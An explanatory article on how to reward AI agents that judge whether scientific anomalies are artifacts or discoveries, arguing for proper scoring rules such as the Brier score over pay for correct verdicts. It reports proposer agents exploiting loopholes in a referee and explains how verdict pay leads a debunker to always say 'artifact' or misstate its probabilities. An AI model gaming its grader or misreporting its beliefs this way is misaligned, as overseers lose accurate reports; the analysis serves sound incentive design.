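# Scoring "artifact or discovery" verdicts: proper scoring rules and outcomes that arrive late

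## Anomalies, artifacts and the agent that judges them

In science, an anomaly is an observation that conflicts with the predictions of accepted theory or a well-tested model. Some anomalies are discoveries, caused by a real phenomenon that the theory or model leaves out. The rest are artifacts of the instrument, the data, the analysis or chance. Telling the two apart has always been a large part of scientific work. It becomes an incentive problem when some AI agents search for anomalies and others check them, because someone has to decide what to reward the checking agents for, and how much.

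How well it works to reward an agent for correct yes-or-no verdicts of "artifact" or "discovery" depends heavily on the base rate, the share of discoveries among the claims in a stated pool before anyone examines them. Rewarding verdicts goes wrong when discoveries are rare. The main remedy is to ask for a probability instead and score it once new data have settled the claim.

### One artifact and one discovery

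In 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, reported an excess of swirling patterns, called B-modes, in the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Gravitational waves from the universe's first moments would leave such patterns, and the team interpreted the signal as evidence of them. According to *The Observational Status of Cosmic Inflation after Planck* (2015), the claimed signal corresponded to a tensor-to-scalar ratio of about 0.16. That ratio compares primordial gravitational waves with primordial ripples in density, and zero would mean no primordial waves.

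Dust in our own galaxy also emits polarized light containing B-modes. Astronomers can separate dust from the background radiation by comparing frequencies, since the brightness of each changes differently with frequency, but BICEP2 observed at only one. Within months, a critique titled *Toward an Understanding of Foreground Emission in the BICEP2 Region* (2014) worked through the uncertainty in the dust and concluded that the dust might leave room for gravitational waves, or might be bright enough to explain the whole excess. This was good debunking work, and its conclusion was closer to a middling probability than a verdict.

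The BICEP2 team and its rivals on the Planck satellite then pooled their data. Planck had mapped the whole sky in polarization at seven frequencies, though much less deeply in any one patch. The combined fit, in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data* (2015), gave strong evidence for dust and no statistically significant evidence for gravitational waves. The BICEP2 team accepted this result, and its later paper *BICEP2 / Keck Array x* (2018) attributes "most or all" of the signal to dust. The telescope had worked and the light was real, but the analysis wrongly attributed a known source's emission to an unknown one, which is enough to make the anomaly an artifact.

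The solar neutrino deficit, by contrast, turned out to be a discovery. Nuclear reactions in the Sun produce neutrinos, nearly massless particles that pass through almost everything, and detectors on Earth kept counting fewer of them than models of the Sun predicted. *Solar Neutrino Observations at the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory* gives the two candidate explanations: the solar models were incomplete, or neutrinos changed type on their way to Earth. A debunker would have had decent grounds for blaming the solar models, because the alternative required neutrinos to do something that the accepted theory of particles did not allow.

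The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, 1,000 tonnes of heavy water two kilometres under Ontario, could tell the explanations apart because it measured two reactions. Only electron neutrinos, the type the Sun makes, set off the first, while all three known types set off the second equally. If the Sun were making fewer neutrinos than the models predicted, both counts would be low. If neutrinos were changing type, the electron count would be low but the total would match the solar model. In 2002, decades after the first measurements, Ahmad, Allen and colleagues reported in *Direct Evidence for Neutrino Flavor Transformation from Neutral-Current Interactions* that the total matched. McDonald's *Sudbury Neutrino Observatory Results* describes the change of type as beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles.

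The dull explanation was right for BICEP2 and wrong for the neutrinos, but the data behind the original claim could not settle either case. Measurements at more frequencies settled it for BICEP2, and measurements of a second reaction settled it for the neutrinos. A debunker that has only the finder's data will often be unable to decide and, if it is honest, will have to report that it is unsure.

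### The arrangement in an AI research system

Suppose one agent, the finder, searches a body of data, finds something that the accepted model does not predict, and files a claim with its data and code. Another agent, the debunker, is rewarded for judging the claim and, if possible, explaining it away. The debunker can rerun the analysis with different choices, check the instrument's records, look for a known source that would give the same signal, or test whether the effect survives in data the finder never touched. It returns a verdict or a probability, with an explanation if it has one. Later some event settles the claim, ideally a replication, which tests the claim with new data. A program then compares the debunker's answer with the outcome and computes a reward. If the debunker is a language model in training, the reward shapes its later behavior, including any habits that quirks in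 the formula encourage.

Systems that search for surprising results already exist. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built one that searches datasets for hypotheses and uses Bayesian surprise as its reward, which is roughly how far a result shifts a language model's beliefs. Domain experts found two-thirds of its discoveries surprising. But a broken sensor can be as surprising as a new effect, so somebody needs to check what the search finds. Agents also introduce artifacts themselves. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) warns of analyses that look correct but contain subtle errors, such as a data selection rule that biases the measurement without anyone noticing.

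No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to combine a debunker rewarded for its verdicts on anomalies with replications that settle them, though several contain parts of this arrangement.

Many systems use instructions to give an agent the role of critic. In *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026), an Advocate and a Skeptic work from opposed prompts without seeing each other's reasoning, and an Arbitrator updates the status of each claim. If their arguments grow too similar, the system reruns both agents and forbids each to repeat the other's points. Google's Co-Scientist, described in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), has one agent that reviews hypotheses and another that pits them against each other in debates. The agents in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025) go further and run a series of experiments, each designed to falsify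 the hypothesis. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose a similar approach as a general standard, under which agents would mainly look for ways a claim can fail.

Trained critics are rarer. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the arrangement in form. A Searcher proposes answers to hard web-search questions, and separate Falsifiers look for counterevidence and return "reject", "survive" or "uncertain". The training reward combines whether the final answer matches the known one, credit for the stages that completed an intermediate step, and a language model's score for each turn, from harmful to critical. A turn can score well for refuting an unsupported hypothesis, but no part of the reward measures whether a Falsifier's verdict was correct. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a critic on scientific questions, rewarding it for turning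 a wrong answer into a right one and penalizing it for abandoning a right answer under pressure. That works for closed-form questions, where a grader can reliably tell right from wrong. Such methods do not carry over directly to a new anomaly, mainly because there is no known answer to grade against.

The referee in *Infinity Machine* (2026) is the nearest thing to a debunker working on real candidate signals. Proposer agents searched the brightness records of about 17,000 stars from NASA's TESS satellite for the dips that planets cause, and the referee accepted or rejected what they found. The proposers learned to exploit loopholes in the referee, and two of its four rewrites were made to close them. The final version accepted 47 of 60 catalogued TESS candidates and none of 80 random fakes. One new candidate survived, at a significance of about three standard deviations, but two explanations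 other than a planet are still open. The reported improvements in the referee came from the rewrites, some of which a human operator prompted after checking the results by hand.

### What the counts show

There is no general figure for how often a claimed anomaly is a discovery, but astronomers have counted in a few places. Most of the signals they counted are anomalies only in the weak sense that they depart from what a model of quiet stars or detector noise predicts. A new planet, for example, doesn't contradict any theory. The counts are still useful because the sorting problem is the same and the people who did the sorting published their filters.

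NASA's Kepler telescope watched stars for periodic dips in brightness. Its software logged every repeating dip above a set strength as a threshold-crossing event. A program called the Robovetter promoted an event to "object of interest" if it resembled a planet's transit or a pair of stars eclipsing each other, and to "planet candidate" if it passed further tests. *Reliability Correction is Key for Robust Kepler Occurrence Rates* (2020) gives the number at each stage, and the 4,034 planet candidates make up 12% of the threshold-crossing events and 50% of the objects of interest.

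The Kepler team measured how often its filter accepted false alarms as planet candidates. *A Probabilistic Approach to Kepler Completeness and Reliability for Exoplanet Occurrence Rates* (2019) explains that the team altered the observed data until it held no true transits and ran the search again, so anything it found had to be a false alarm. For small candidates with periods longer than about 200 days, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII* (2017) puts the catalogue's reliability near 50%. The filter also rejected signals it should have kept. When the team inserted artificial planets into the data, the tests for signals unlike a transit rejected about 12% of them, according to *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020).

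Gravitational-wave astronomers publish a probability with each candidate signal. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA detectors are built to detect ripples in space from merging black holes and neutron stars, and search programs give each candidate a false-alarm rate and a value called p_astro. The false-alarm rate is how often noise alone would produce something ranked at least as high. p_astro is the probability that the source is astrophysical, so 1 − p_astro is the probability that it is terrestrial noise. The sum of p_astro over a set of candidates is the expected number of real signals among them. *GWTC-5.0* (2026) covers the second part of the detectors' fourth observing run, and *Lurkers at the Threshold* (2026) examines borderline candidates from the preceding catalogue.

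*DIPS-OjOS I* (2026), a project on oddly shaped transits, comes closest to dealing with anomalies in the full sense. Its collaborators looked at 555 real transits and flagged 363 as anomalous. Experts then kept 88. Based on the collaborators' error rates on simulated data, nearly 400 of the transits should have held genuine signals. The simulations had left out the data gaps, active stars and poor model fits that imitate the shapes the project was looking for.

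| Pool, after its filter | Claims | Counted or estimated as real | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave triggers below threshold (*GWTC-5.0*) | 1,725 | about 32 | 2% |
| Kepler threshold-crossing events | 34,032 | 4,034 planet candidates | 12% |
| Transits flagged as odd (*DIPS-OjOS I*) | 363 | 88 viable candidates | 24% |
| Kepler objects of interest | 8,054 | 4,034 planet candidates | 50% |
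| Borderline gravitational-wave candidates (*Lurkers at the Threshold*) | 42 | about 29 | 68% |
| High-significance gravitational-wave alerts (*GWTC-5.0*) | 114 | 105 not retracted | 92% |

The shares range from 2% to 92%. The three gravitational-wave rows come from the same kind of detector looking for the same kind of event, and differ mostly in where the threshold was set. A base rate therefore applies only to a particular pool and filter, and a single figure for "anomalies" would be meaningless. The share for claims of new physics is presumably well below most of those listed here, and replication rates in social science come from yet another pool.

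"Real" also means something different from row to row, and none of the figures is a count of cases confirmed to be real. The 92% is surely too high. When the gravitational-wave teams reran their searches with the full data, two of the 105 surviving alerts fell below even odds of being real and three dropped out of the catalogue. One alert's estimated false-alarm rate rose from below one in 100,000 years to about one in 35 days. Search programs can also give the same event very different scores. For the candidate GW240420_175625, one program gave a p_astro of 0.98 and another gave 0.02.

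### A running example

An invented pool of 1,000 anomalies illustrates how payment is calculated. Fifty of them are discoveries, a base rate of 5%, and the other 950 are artifacts. The debunker gives the verdict "discovery" for 30 of the discoveries and, wrongly, for 38 of the artifacts.

| | Really a discovery | Really an artifact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict "discovery" | 30 (hits) | 38 (false alarms) | 68 |
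| Verdict "artifact" | 20 (misses) | 912 (correct dismissals) | 932 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

This debunker has skill. It catches 60% of the discoveries and raises a false alarm on only 4% of the artifacts. Discoveries make up 5% of the pool, but they make up 44% of the 68 anomalies it flags (30 of them) and about 2% of the 932 it dismisses. More than half of its "discovery" verdicts are still wrong, because artifacts far outnumber discoveries. Suppose the same debunker, with the same skill, judged a pool of 1,000 anomalies that included 500 discoveries, close to the share among Kepler's objects of interest. It would produce 300 hits and 20 false alarms, so 94% of its "discovery" verdicts would be right.

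## Why paying for correct verdicts rewards always saying "artifact"

The simplest way to reward the debunker in the running example is to pay 1 for each correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. The debunker then earns 942, from 30 correct "discovery" verdicts and 912 correct "artifact" verdicts. A program that prints "artifact" for every claim, without looking at any data, earns 950.

### The argument, premise by premise

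1. A correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong verdict earns 0, whichever kind of error it is.
2. The debunker gives the verdict with the higher expected reward.
3. If a claim has probability p of being a discovery, "discovery" earns p on average and "artifact" earns 1 − p. "Artifact" is therefore the better verdict whenever p is below one half.
4. Discoveries are so rare in the pool that the debunker's evidence never lifts a claim above one half.

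So the debunker should say "artifact" every time. If the debunker does pursue its reward, only the claim about rarity is open to dispute, and whether that claim holds depends on the pool and the quality of the evidence.

At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 19 to 1 against a discovery. The debunker flags 60% of discoveries and 4% of artifacts, so a flag is 15 times as likely for a discovery as for an artifact. That reduces the odds to 19 to 15 against, or a 44% chance (30 of 68) that a flagged claim is real. For that chance to exceed one half, the evidence would have to be more than 19 times as likely for a discovery as for an artifact, or more than 99 times as likely at a base rate of 1%.

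By contrast, in the pool with 500 discoveries, the same debunker earns 780 and always saying "artifact" earns 500. The two earn the same when the base rate of discoveries is one in sixteen. Of the astronomical pools in the previous section, only the gravitational-wave triggers below threshold, at 2%, had a lower base rate. Claims of new physics probably have a lower one too.

Paying for correct verdicts doesn't always push a skilled debunker into saying "artifact" every time. The 44% is an average, and a good debunker would know which of its 68 flagged claims are the strong ones. Suppose it can pick out 20 of them, of which 16 are real. If it says "discovery" for those 20 and "artifact" for everything else, it earns 962, more than the constant answer earns. But the other 48 flagged claims, 14 of them real, still get the verdict "artifact". They have a 29% chance of being discoveries, nearly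 six times the base rate, and anyone who sees only the verdicts can't tell them from claims with a 2% chance.

Learning algorithms can end up always giving the same answer even when no agent is trying to game a score. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, often prunes its tree to a single node when all classes but one are rare. The tree then assigns every case to the common class, which makes it useless if missing a rare case is a serious error. Accuracy is still a very common metric. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey the metrics in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common at two of them, the machine learning conference ICML and the algorithmic fairness conference FAccT.

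### Finley's tornado forecasts

Meteorologists ran into this problem in 1884. That spring Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps studied surface weather maps and declared conditions in each of 18 districts favorable or unfavorable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
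|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right in 2,708 of 2,803 forecasts, or 96.6%. Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Gilbert called it a "serious fallacy" to treat "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult forecasts when tornadoes were so rare.

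Finley's forecasts were nevertheless informative. Tornadoes followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and 0.9% of his other forecasts. The overall rate was 1.8%, so a tornado was about 15 times as likely as usual when he forecast one. Some of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported, since Finley thought his 800-odd reporting stations were too few to cover the districts.

Finley could have raised his score by warning less often. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, calculates what would have happened if Finley had flipped a coin before each tornado forecast and withdrawn the forecast on tails. His hits would have fallen from 28 to about 14, but his false alarms would have fallen by more, from 72 to about 37, so his proportion correct would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%.

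Finley's critics argued about how to grade forecasts he had already made. According to Murphy, nobody in the 1880s debate seems to have asked how a measure might change what forecasters choose to forecast. Glenn Brier, for whom the Brier score is named, discussed that question in 1950. It is the main question for a debunker whose training reward is the measure.

### Gilbert's and Peirce's measures

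Gilbert proposed a "ratio of success" that gives no credit for hits a forecaster would get by luck. If the forecasts had nothing to do with the weather, the expected number of hits would be the number of tornado forecasts times the number of tornadoes, divided by the number of occasions. For Finley that is 100 × 51 / 2,803, or about 1.8. Gilbert subtracted these chance hits from both halves of a fraction:

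ratio of success = (hits − chance hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − chance hits)

Finley's forecasts score 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216. The debunker in the running example, with 3.4 chance hits, scores 0.31. Always answering "artifact" produces no hits and no chance hits, so it scores zero.

The philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce offered a simpler measure later in 1884, in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*:

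Peirce's measure = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Finley's hit rate is the share of tornadoes that he forecast, 28/51, and his false-alarm rate is the share of tornado-free occasions on which he forecast a tornado, 72/2,752. The difference is 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523, compared with 0.60 − 0.04 = 0.56 for the debunker.

Peirce derived his score by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the predictions and a random guesser makes the rest. If the guesser says "tornado" with probability q, the hit rate is i + (1 − i)q and the false-alarm rate is (1 − i)q. Subtracting the second from the first gives i. By this measure, Finley did as well as someone who had perfect knowledge for 52% of the predictions and guessed the rest at random. Constant answers score zero, because always saying "tornado" makes both rates 1 and never saying it makes both rates 0.

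Peirce's measure also penalizes withdrawing tornado forecasts at random. Withdrawing half of them by coin flip halves both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and Stephenson puts Finley's resulting score at 0.261. A debunker, however, doesn't have to choose at random. In the running example, saying "discovery" for one more claim raises the hit rate by 1/50 if the claim is real and the false-alarm rate by 1/950 if it isn't. A hit therefore adds 19 times as much to the score as a false alarm subtracts, so saying "discovery" raises the expected score for any claim whose probability of being real is above 5%, the base rate.

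Suppose 100 of the 932 dismissed claims each have a 10% chance of being real, and 10 of them are real. A debunker that also calls those 100 discoveries raises its score from 0.56 to 0.67, but the share of its "discovery" verdicts that are right falls from 44% to 24%. Stephenson points out that false alarms hardly affect the score when events are rare. Doubling Finley's false alarms to 144 would lower his score only from 0.523 to 0.497.

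### Changing the weights

Averaging the accuracy on each class gives both classes equal weight. Researchers now usually call this balanced accuracy, and it is equivalent to Peirce's measure on another scale. In the running example, the debunker scores (0.60 + 0.96) / 2 = 0.78 and any constant answer scores 0.50. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) uses balanced accuracy to test whether language models can spot wrong steps in a chain of reasoning, because most steps are correct and a model could get high ordinary accuracy by approving everything.

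Another option is to pay a bonus for correct "discovery" verdicts, so that a correct "discovery" earns B and a correct "artifact" still earns 1. "Discovery" is then the better verdict when pB is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is above 1/(1 + B). The table shows what three policies earn in the running example as B grows.

| Pay for a correct "discovery" | Say "discovery" above | Always "artifact" | The debunker's 68 flags | Always "discovery" |
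|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 950 | 942 | 50 |
| 2 | 33% | 950 | 972 | 100 |
| 19 | 5% | 950 | 1,482 | 950 |
| 60 | 1.6% | 950 | 2,712 | 3,000 |

A bonus of 2 is enough to make the debunker's flags worth reporting. A bonus of 19 makes the 50 discoveries worth as much in total as the 950 artifacts, which is equal class weighting again. A bonus of 60 is too large, and a program that prints "discovery" for every claim earns the most. Reporting the debunker's own flags is the best of the three policies only when the bonus is between about 1.3 and 46, and finding that range requires knowing the base rate and the debunker's skill.

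*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) applies a bonus of this kind in training. Its reward model judges whether sentences are correct, and 86.86% of the training labels are "correct". The researchers added a reward for catching incorrect sentences and a penalty for missing them, and report that performance improved. This is decent evidence that a bonus can make a model less inclined to give the majority answer, but the size of the bonus still determines how likely an error must be before the model should flag a sentence.

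A score can also penalize errors according to the harm they do. Flores and colleagues set the penalty for a false alarm at c and the penalty for a miss at 1 − c. If the probabilities are accurate, the best rule is to call a result a discovery when its probability of being one exceeds c. Rewarding correct verdicts is the special case where c is one half, which treats a missed discovery and a false alarm as equally bad. Elkan shows that any two-by-two table of penalties reduces to a single threshold, provided that errors are penalized more than correct answers. The idea goes back to the Finley debate. According to Murphy, Nichols argued in 1890 that a probability too low to justify an ordinary forecast might still justify a tornado warning, because so much more was at stake.

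Adjusting the training data has the same aim. By Elkan's formula, an algorithm that normally decides at 50% will decide at 5% if it trains on only one nineteenth of the artifacts, which means keeping 50 of the 950 to match the number of discoveries. He adds that this has little effect on some standard methods, and recommends estimating probabilities from the unadjusted data and then applying the threshold. *On the Statistical Consistency of Algorithms for Binary Classification under Class Imbalance* (Menon, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2013) proves that, under mild conditions, both approaches converge on the best achievable balanced accuracy as data accumulate.

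*Online Classification with Complex Metrics* (2016) and *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) show that, for broad families of more elaborate measures, the best rule is still a threshold on the probability, except that claims exactly at the threshold may need to be decided at random. Gilbert's ratio works this way too. At the debunker's current score of 0.31, flagging more claims would raise the ratio only if their chance of being real were above about 27%.

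Penalizing wrong answers and allowing abstention helps a little more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target in their instructions. A wrong answer loses 1 point if the target is 50% and 9 points if it is 90%, and "I don't know" scores zero. With the lower target, a debunker would still call a claim with a 44% chance of being a discovery an artifact, because that earns 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 points on average. With the higher target, either verdict on such a claim loses points on average, so the debunker abstains on its 68 flagged claims and dismisses the rest. It scores 732, compared with 500 for always saying "artifact". The abstentions single out the promising claims, but the debunker would also answer "I don't know" for any other claim with a probability between 10% and 90%.

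### When a verdict is enough

Sometimes a laboratory only needs to know whether the probability of a discovery is above a threshold. Suppose its only decision about each claim is whether to use 10 hours of telescope time on a replication, and it values a confirmed discovery at 100 hours. If the replication would settle the matter, it is worth doing whenever the probability of a discovery is above 10%. The laboratory can penalize the debunker 10 points for a false alarm and 90 for a miss, and a yes-or-no answer is then enough for the decision. It would be better to label the answers "replicate" and "don't replicate", because otherwise a claim with an 11% chance of being real would be labeled "discovery".

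This works because the laboratory knows its costs and has only one use for the answer. Flores and colleagues recommend fixed-threshold measures for such cases, and probability scores where the stakes are uncertain or vary between users. In prostate cancer screening, their example, patients differ in how they weigh the side effects of unnecessary treatment against the risk of death. Users of verdicts on anomalies also differ. A group with spare telescope time might follow up a claim at 10%, while a journal might want 95% before announcing a new particle. A laboratory that can run only 20 replications needs to rank the 68 flagged claims, which it can't do if every verdict is "discovery".

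We can estimate rough probabilities from verdicts by using a track record. In 1893 the climatologist Wladimir Köppen calculated how often a tornado followed each kind of forecast Finley made: 28% of the time after "tornado" and 0.9% of the time after "no tornado". The same calculation gives 44% and 2% for the debunker. But two verdicts can yield only two probabilities, and these go out of date if the debunker changes its threshold to suit a new reward. A proper scoring rule gives the debunker a reason to state a separate probability for each claim, because it earns the highest reward on average by stating its real belief.

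A probability can also be adjusted for a different pool of claims. Elkan gives a formula for updating it when the base rate changes, assuming that discoveries look the same in both pools and so do artifacts. By that formula, a claim with a 44% chance of being real at a base rate of 5% has a 94% chance at a base rate of 50%. Whoever pays for the replications can then apply their own threshold, and change it when telescope time gets cheaper, without having the debunker judge the claims again.

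## Paying for a probability with a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. The rule is proper if a debunker maximizes its expected payment by stating its real belief, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower expected payment.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement, in 1956, of the condition such a score must meet.

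### Which payments reward honesty

In the formulas below, q is the probability the debunker believes, r is the probability it states, and x is the outcome, 1 for a discovery and 0 for an artifact.

The obvious scheme is to pay the probability that the debunker placed on the true outcome, which is r for a discovery and 1 − r for an artifact. The expected payment is

qr + (1 − q)(1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)r

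Whenever q is below one half, the expected score falls as r rises. A debunker whose estimate is 44% therefore does best to state 0%, which earns 0.56 on average, compared with 0.51 for stating 44%. Over the 1,000 claims in the running example, a program that always states 0% earns 950. The debunker earns only 927 if it states its actual estimates, which are 44.1% for the 68 claims it flags and 2.1% for the other 932. Jolliffe and Stephenson's *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* shows that this linear score always favors moving a forecast to 0 or 1, so a laboratory that uses it will get yes-or-no verdicts instead of the probabilities it asked for.

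The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error. Its penalty is (r − x)², and the expected penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The debunker can't change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A misstatement adds (r − q)² to the expected penalty, so stating 0% adds 0.19 for a claim with a 44% chance but only 0.0005 for a claim with a 2.1% chance. The laboratory can pay the debunker a fixed fee minus the penalty.

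The logarithmic score has a penalty of −ln r for a discovery and −ln(1 − r) for an artifact. The expected penalty is −q ln r − (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and its slope as r changes is

(r − q) / (r(1 − r))

The slope is negative when r is below q and positive when r is above q, so the expected penalty is lowest only at r = q. This score is therefore also strictly proper.

A rule that rewards correct verdicts can also be proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list a zero-one score that gives 1 point if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens. It is proper because forecasters can't expect to score higher by misstating their beliefs. It isn't strictly proper, because a debunker that believes the probability is 2% gets the same score by stating 0%, 2% or 49%.

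### The general form

Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that proper rules all have one form, and Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of the result. Start with any convex function G, meaning a curve over the range from 0 to 1 that never bends downward, and let G′(r) be its slope at r. The payment is then

S(r, x) = G(r) + (x − r)G′(r)

Apart from some technical conditions on infinite payments, a rule is proper if and only if it comes from a convex function in this way. It is strictly proper if and only if the curve has no straight stretches.

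*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains the formula with tangent lines. When the debunker states r, its payment is set by the line tangent to the curve at r. The line's height at 1 is the payment for a discovery, and its height at 0 is the payment for an artifact. If the debunker's real belief is q, its expected payment is the line's height at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no tangent is higher at q than the one that touches the curve there. The debunker therefore can't raise its expected payment by stating anything other than q.

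The Brier score, with its sign reversed to make it a payment, comes from G(r) = −r(1 − r). The logarithmic score comes from G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). For verdict pay, G(r) is the larger of r and 1 − r, so its graph is a V. Because the arms of the V are straight, every stated probability on the same side of one half earns the same. How sharply G bends also determines how much more an informed debunker earns than an uninformed one, and so whether investigating is worth the effort.

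Proper rules are also closely connected to the thresholds in the previous section, where a user with threshold c loses c from a false alarm and 1 − c from a miss. Averaging that loss equally over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives exactly half the Brier score. The logarithmic score uses a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) instead, so thresholds close to 0 and 1 count for far more. Gneiting and Raftery trace this view of proper scores as weighted averages over thresholds to work by Schervish in 1989. A strictly proper rule is a natural choice for a laboratory that doesn't know who will use the debunker's answers, because it gives some weight to every user's threshold.

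### Why calibration doesn't defeat the constant answer

A forecaster is well calibrated if, among the claims it gives a 10% chance of being discoveries, about 10% are. Calibration alone isn't enough for the laboratory, which also needs to know which claims to follow up. In the running example, exactly 5% of the 1,000 claims are discoveries, so a debunker that says "5%" for every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the laboratory choose among them.

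*A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), by the same Murphy who later wrote the history of the Finley affair, separates the Brier score into parts that make the problem visible:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Computing the parts starts with grouping the claims by the probability the debunker stated. Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and it depends only on the pool. Discrimination measures how far the groups differ from the pool. It is the squared difference between each group's share of discoveries and b, averaged over all claims. Calibration error is the squared difference between each group's share of discoveries and its stated probability, also averaged over all claims. Forecasting texts usually call discrimination "resolution", a word that elsewhere means the event that settles a claim.

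Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the split by comparing the debunker's forecasts with two other sets. Corrected forecasts replace each stated probability with the actual share of discoveries in its group, and constant forecasts always give the base rate. Calibration error is how much the correction improves the score. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the constant ones, and uncertainty is the score of the constant forecasts. When the three are combined, the other scores cancel and leave the debunker's own score. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, including the logarithmic one.

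For the constant answer of 5%, uncertainty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the other two parts are zero, so the Brier score is 0.0475. For the informed debunker, which states 44.1% or 2.1%, the calibration error is zero apart from rounding, and the discrimination is

0.068 × (0.441 − 0.05)² + 0.932 × (0.021 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.0112

Its Brier score is therefore about 0.0363, an improvement of 23.5% on the constant answer. The table adds some other ways to answer.

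| What the debunker states | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every claim | 0.0475 | 0 | 0 | 0.0475 |
| 0% for every claim | 0.0475 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0500 |
| 100% for its 68 flags, 0% for the rest | 0.0475 | 0.0112 | 0.0217 | 0.0580 |
| 44.1% for its 68 flags, 2.1% for the rest | 0.0475 | 0.0112 | 0 | 0.0363 |
| 80% for its 20 best flags, 29.2% for the other 48, 2.1% for the rest | 0.0475 | 0.0148 | 0 | 0.0327 |

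The row with 100% and 0% shows why the informed debunker lost to a constant answer under verdict pay. It could tell claims apart as well as it does in the row below, but a verdict is a claim of certainty, and the calibration error outweighed the discrimination. When the debunker can state 44.1%, it is no longer penalized for being unsure. In the last row, it can also pick out its 20 strongest flags, and probabilities let it earn something for what it knows about the other 48.

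In any field, a forecast that never changes can't distinguish likely cases from unlikely ones. *Assessment and added value estimation of an ensemble approach* (2015), a paper on forecasting sunlight, notes that always forecasting the sample's long-run frequencies gives perfect calibration by definition but no discrimination.

The split is useful for diagnosing a debunker's weaknesses, but a laboratory should base payment on the whole score rather than on discrimination alone. Discrimination depends only on how the debunker sorts claims into groups, so a debunker that swapped its labels, stating 2.1% for its flags and 44.1% for everything else, would have the same discrimination. The measured value can also mislead when nearly every claim gets its own probability. With one claim per group, each group's share of discoveries is 0 or 1, so even random numbers appear to discriminate perfectly.

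### Payment relative to a baseline

Under a plain Brier score the constant answer loses to the informed one, but it can still earn a comfortable income. If the laboratory pays 1 minus the penalty for each claim, the constant 5% earns 952.5 over the pool and the informed debunker earns 963.7. The remedy is to choose a baseline probability in advance, for example the share of discoveries among earlier claims, and to pay only for improvement on it. With a baseline of 5%, the payment is

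(0.05 − x)² − (r − x)²

A debunker that always states 5% now earns exactly zero on every claim. Stating its true probability still maximizes its expected pay, because (0.05 − x)² depends only on the outcome. Waghmare and Ziegel state more generally that adding a function of the outcome to a score, or multiplying the score by a positive constant, doesn't change the best report. The laboratory can therefore scale the payments to fit its budget.

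| What the debunker states, and the outcome | Claims | Pay per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44.1%, discovery | 30 | +0.590 | +17.7 |
| 44.1%, artifact | 38 | −0.192 | −7.3 |
| 2.1%, discovery | 20 | −0.055 | −1.1 |
| 2.1%, artifact | 912 | +0.002 | +1.9 |
| All claims | 1,000 | +0.011 | +11.2 |

If a debunker honestly reports its probability q that a claim is a discovery, its expected payment is (q − 0.05)², the squared distance between q and the 5% baseline. A claim that it raises from 5% to 44% earns 0.15 on average. A claim that it proves to be an artifact earns 0.0025, because the baseline already made that outcome very likely. The rule therefore stops rewarding a debunker for always saying "artifact", but it also pays almost nothing for showing that a claim is an artifact, which is most of a debunker's ordinary work.

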